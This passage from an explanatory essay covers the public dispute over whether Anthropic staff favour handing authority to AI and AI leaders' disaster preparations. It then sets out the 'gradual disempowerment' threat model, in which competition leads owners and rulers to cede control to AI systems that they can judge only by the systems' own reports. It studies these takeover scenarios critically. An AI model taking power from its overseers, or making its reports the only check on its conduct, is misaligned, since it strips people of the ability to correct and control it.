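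Neither man named Anthropic. Three days later, *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported in Axios that their remarks were directed at the company's worldview. People familiar with discussions inside Anthropic told Mills that some employees agreed that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Mills also cited Dario Amodei, who said in February of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. In 2024 he predicted that AI would lead research and give orders to humans, and described one possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources. Mills included his view that there will be "many cases where we do want to stay in charge" even if people make worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson told her that Amodei has often argued for human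 control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted to surrender human free will. NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* prints his whole post. He compared government by AI to autocracy, whose defenders have always claimed that it decides faster and better. Even if they were right, he wrote, society should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or security". He treated automating particular tasks, such as driving or designing a drug, as a separate matter. He favoured it in many cases but wanted limits on AI that builds its own successors, and perhaps delays where automation would destroy many jobs. He accused some rival executives of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning", saying they repeat slogans about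 human control while selling much the same products.

Axios stood by the report. Its spokesperson told Castro that Mills was "one of the best in the business" and that her article "speaks for itself" and had covered Anthropic's response at length (*Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, 2026).

Mills and Amodei could both be right, because her main claim was about employees and his post doesn't discuss what they believe. Her claim rests on anonymous sources, so outsiders can't tell how many employees hold the view. Amodei's record mostly supports him. Mowshowitz, in *Being Against Handoverism*, found the denial consistent with Amodei's other public statements. The closest thing to contrary evidence Mowshowitz could find was an old company slide describing a "utopia ruled by god in a box", which he doubted had gone through full corporate approval. But Amodei had a commercial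 reason to answer firmly. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, noted that Anthropic had gone public the week before and that its shares had just fallen below their opening-day price. Amodei's rivals also gain if the public comes to see Anthropic as the company that wants machines in charge.

Amodei's line between governing and doing tasks will be hard to maintain. An AI that drafts a national budget is doing a task, but if no minister understands the draft well enough to change it, the AI has in effect made the decision. Something similar is already happening inside the labs. Anthropic told investors that Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions to its code in September, while Amodei says it would not be safe for Claude to build new frontier models without meaningful supervision. Mowshowitz thinks most lab leaders sincerely dislike the idea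 of handing control to AI but have no workable plan to avoid it. He thinks the only reliable way to avoid it is not to build superintelligence.

### Private escape

Some rich people have prepared for disasters. In a 2016 profile in *The New Yorker*, Altman said he kept guns, gold, antibiotics and gas masks, and had land on the Californian coast that he could fly to. *Wired* reported in 2023 that Mark Zuckerberg's estate in Hawaii would include an underground shelter of about 5,000 square feet. The journalist Karen Hao writes in *Empire of AI* (2025) that Sutskever told OpenAI colleagues they would build a bunker before releasing AGI, though there is no sign that OpenAI built one.

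None of this is good evidence that AI leaders expect a catastrophe and plan to shelter from it. A $50 million shelter would cost someone with $100 billion 0.05% of his fortune, so he might buy one against a danger he considers very unlikely. People also build shelters because they fear war, disease or burglars.

A bunker could help its owner survive riots or a pandemic that AI had caused, but it would be little use against a superintelligence that was looking for him. Distance may not help either. OpenAI says Musk told its founders that he needed $80 billion for a city on Mars. According to a 2017 article in *Vanity Fair*, he told Hassabis that Mars could be a refuge if AI turned on humanity, and Hassabis replied that the AI would follow. Leaders who believe Hassabis can't treat escape as a substitute for preventing the disaster.

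### How owners and rulers could lose control too

A small group might use AI to seize power at home, but it would still have to keep that power from the AI. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues explain in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) how people could lose control without any coup or rebellion. Their argument has four steps:

1. Economies and governments serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers.
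2. AI becomes better and cheaper at this work, and organisations that use it outcompete those that don't.
3. Institutions that no longer need people respond less to what people want.
4. Each loss makes the others harder to reverse. For example, companies run by AI could use their wealth to change the laws that protect voters.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that this could happen even if every AI system did what its user intended. Ordinary workers would be affected first, and rulers might gain at that stage. Ball points out in *These Parchment Barriers* that a state with automated soldiers and officials might also collect its revenue from data centres, so it would no longer depend on taxpayers either.

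The same competition then affects the people in charge. *The Silent Consensus*, an OpenAI essay that gives only Ball's own views, describes a hypothetical company whose AI does research, negotiates contracts and decides where to invest. If human involvement only slows the company down, its managers and owners have a strong incentive to "take their hands off the wheel". Suppose two companies start at the same size. One lets AI decide everything and grows by 20% a year, while the other's owner insists on approving major decisions and grows by 10%. The cautious owner can keep control of his company, but its share of their combined size falls from half to about 30% after ten years and 15% after twenty.

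An owner who hands control of his company to an AI still has his shares and can in theory dismiss the AI. But he would have to judge the AI by its own reports, and he might have no person able to replace it. A president whose advisers, generals and tax collectors were AIs would be in the same position. The Merovingian kings of the Franks kept their throne for generations while their chief ministers governed. In 751 one of those ministers, Pepin, deposed the last king and became king himself.

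Ball leaves open whether a few people would keep extraordinary power or everyone would lose power together. For a few people to keep it, someone would have to direct very capable AI systems for decades without depending on the systems' judgement, and nobody has shown how to do that.

### Why this is a reason for restraint, and when it fails

People who controlled earlier technologies didn't have to worry that the technology itself would take power from them. Railways could carry rebels to the capital, and nuclear weapons could kill the leaders who owned them, but neither could rule in their place. If superintelligence would take power from everyone, the most powerful people have the most to lose and are also best able to stop it.

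This reason applies only to leaders who expect to lose control. Suppose that a leader who holds back has a 90% chance of keeping what he has, and that building superintelligence would give him something he values M times as much if he stayed in control and nothing if he didn't. He does better on average by building if his chance of staying in control is more than 0.9/M. That threshold is 75% if M is 1.2, 45% if M is 2, and 9% if M is 10. A billionaire may not value a fortune ten times larger nearly ten times as much, so M should be low for people satisfied with what they have. It is higher for someone who wants to settle Mars, defeat ageing or decide how the world is run.

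Gradual loss of control is also easy to ignore, because each step of delegation may bring a profit this year, while the loss may come decades later, under a successor. An elderly president or a chief executive with five years left in the job has little selfish reason to refuse to delegate. A sudden loss of control during their term should worry them much more, which may be why the labs' leaders have talked more about swarms of hacking agents than about gradual dependence on AI.

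Some leaders may not see losing power to AI as a loss, so fear of it would not restrain them. A *New York Times* account quoted in *OpenAI email archives* describes an argument at Musk's birthday party, in which Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, said that people would merge with machines and that the best of many kinds of intelligence would win. When Musk objected that the machines would destroy humanity, Page accused him of favouring his own species.

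Even leaders who fear superintelligence may keep building it because they expect others to. Musk has said for more than a decade that superintelligence will leave people "like pet Labradors". He has backed technology that links brains to computers so that people can keep up, but he still runs a lab that competes to build frontier AI.
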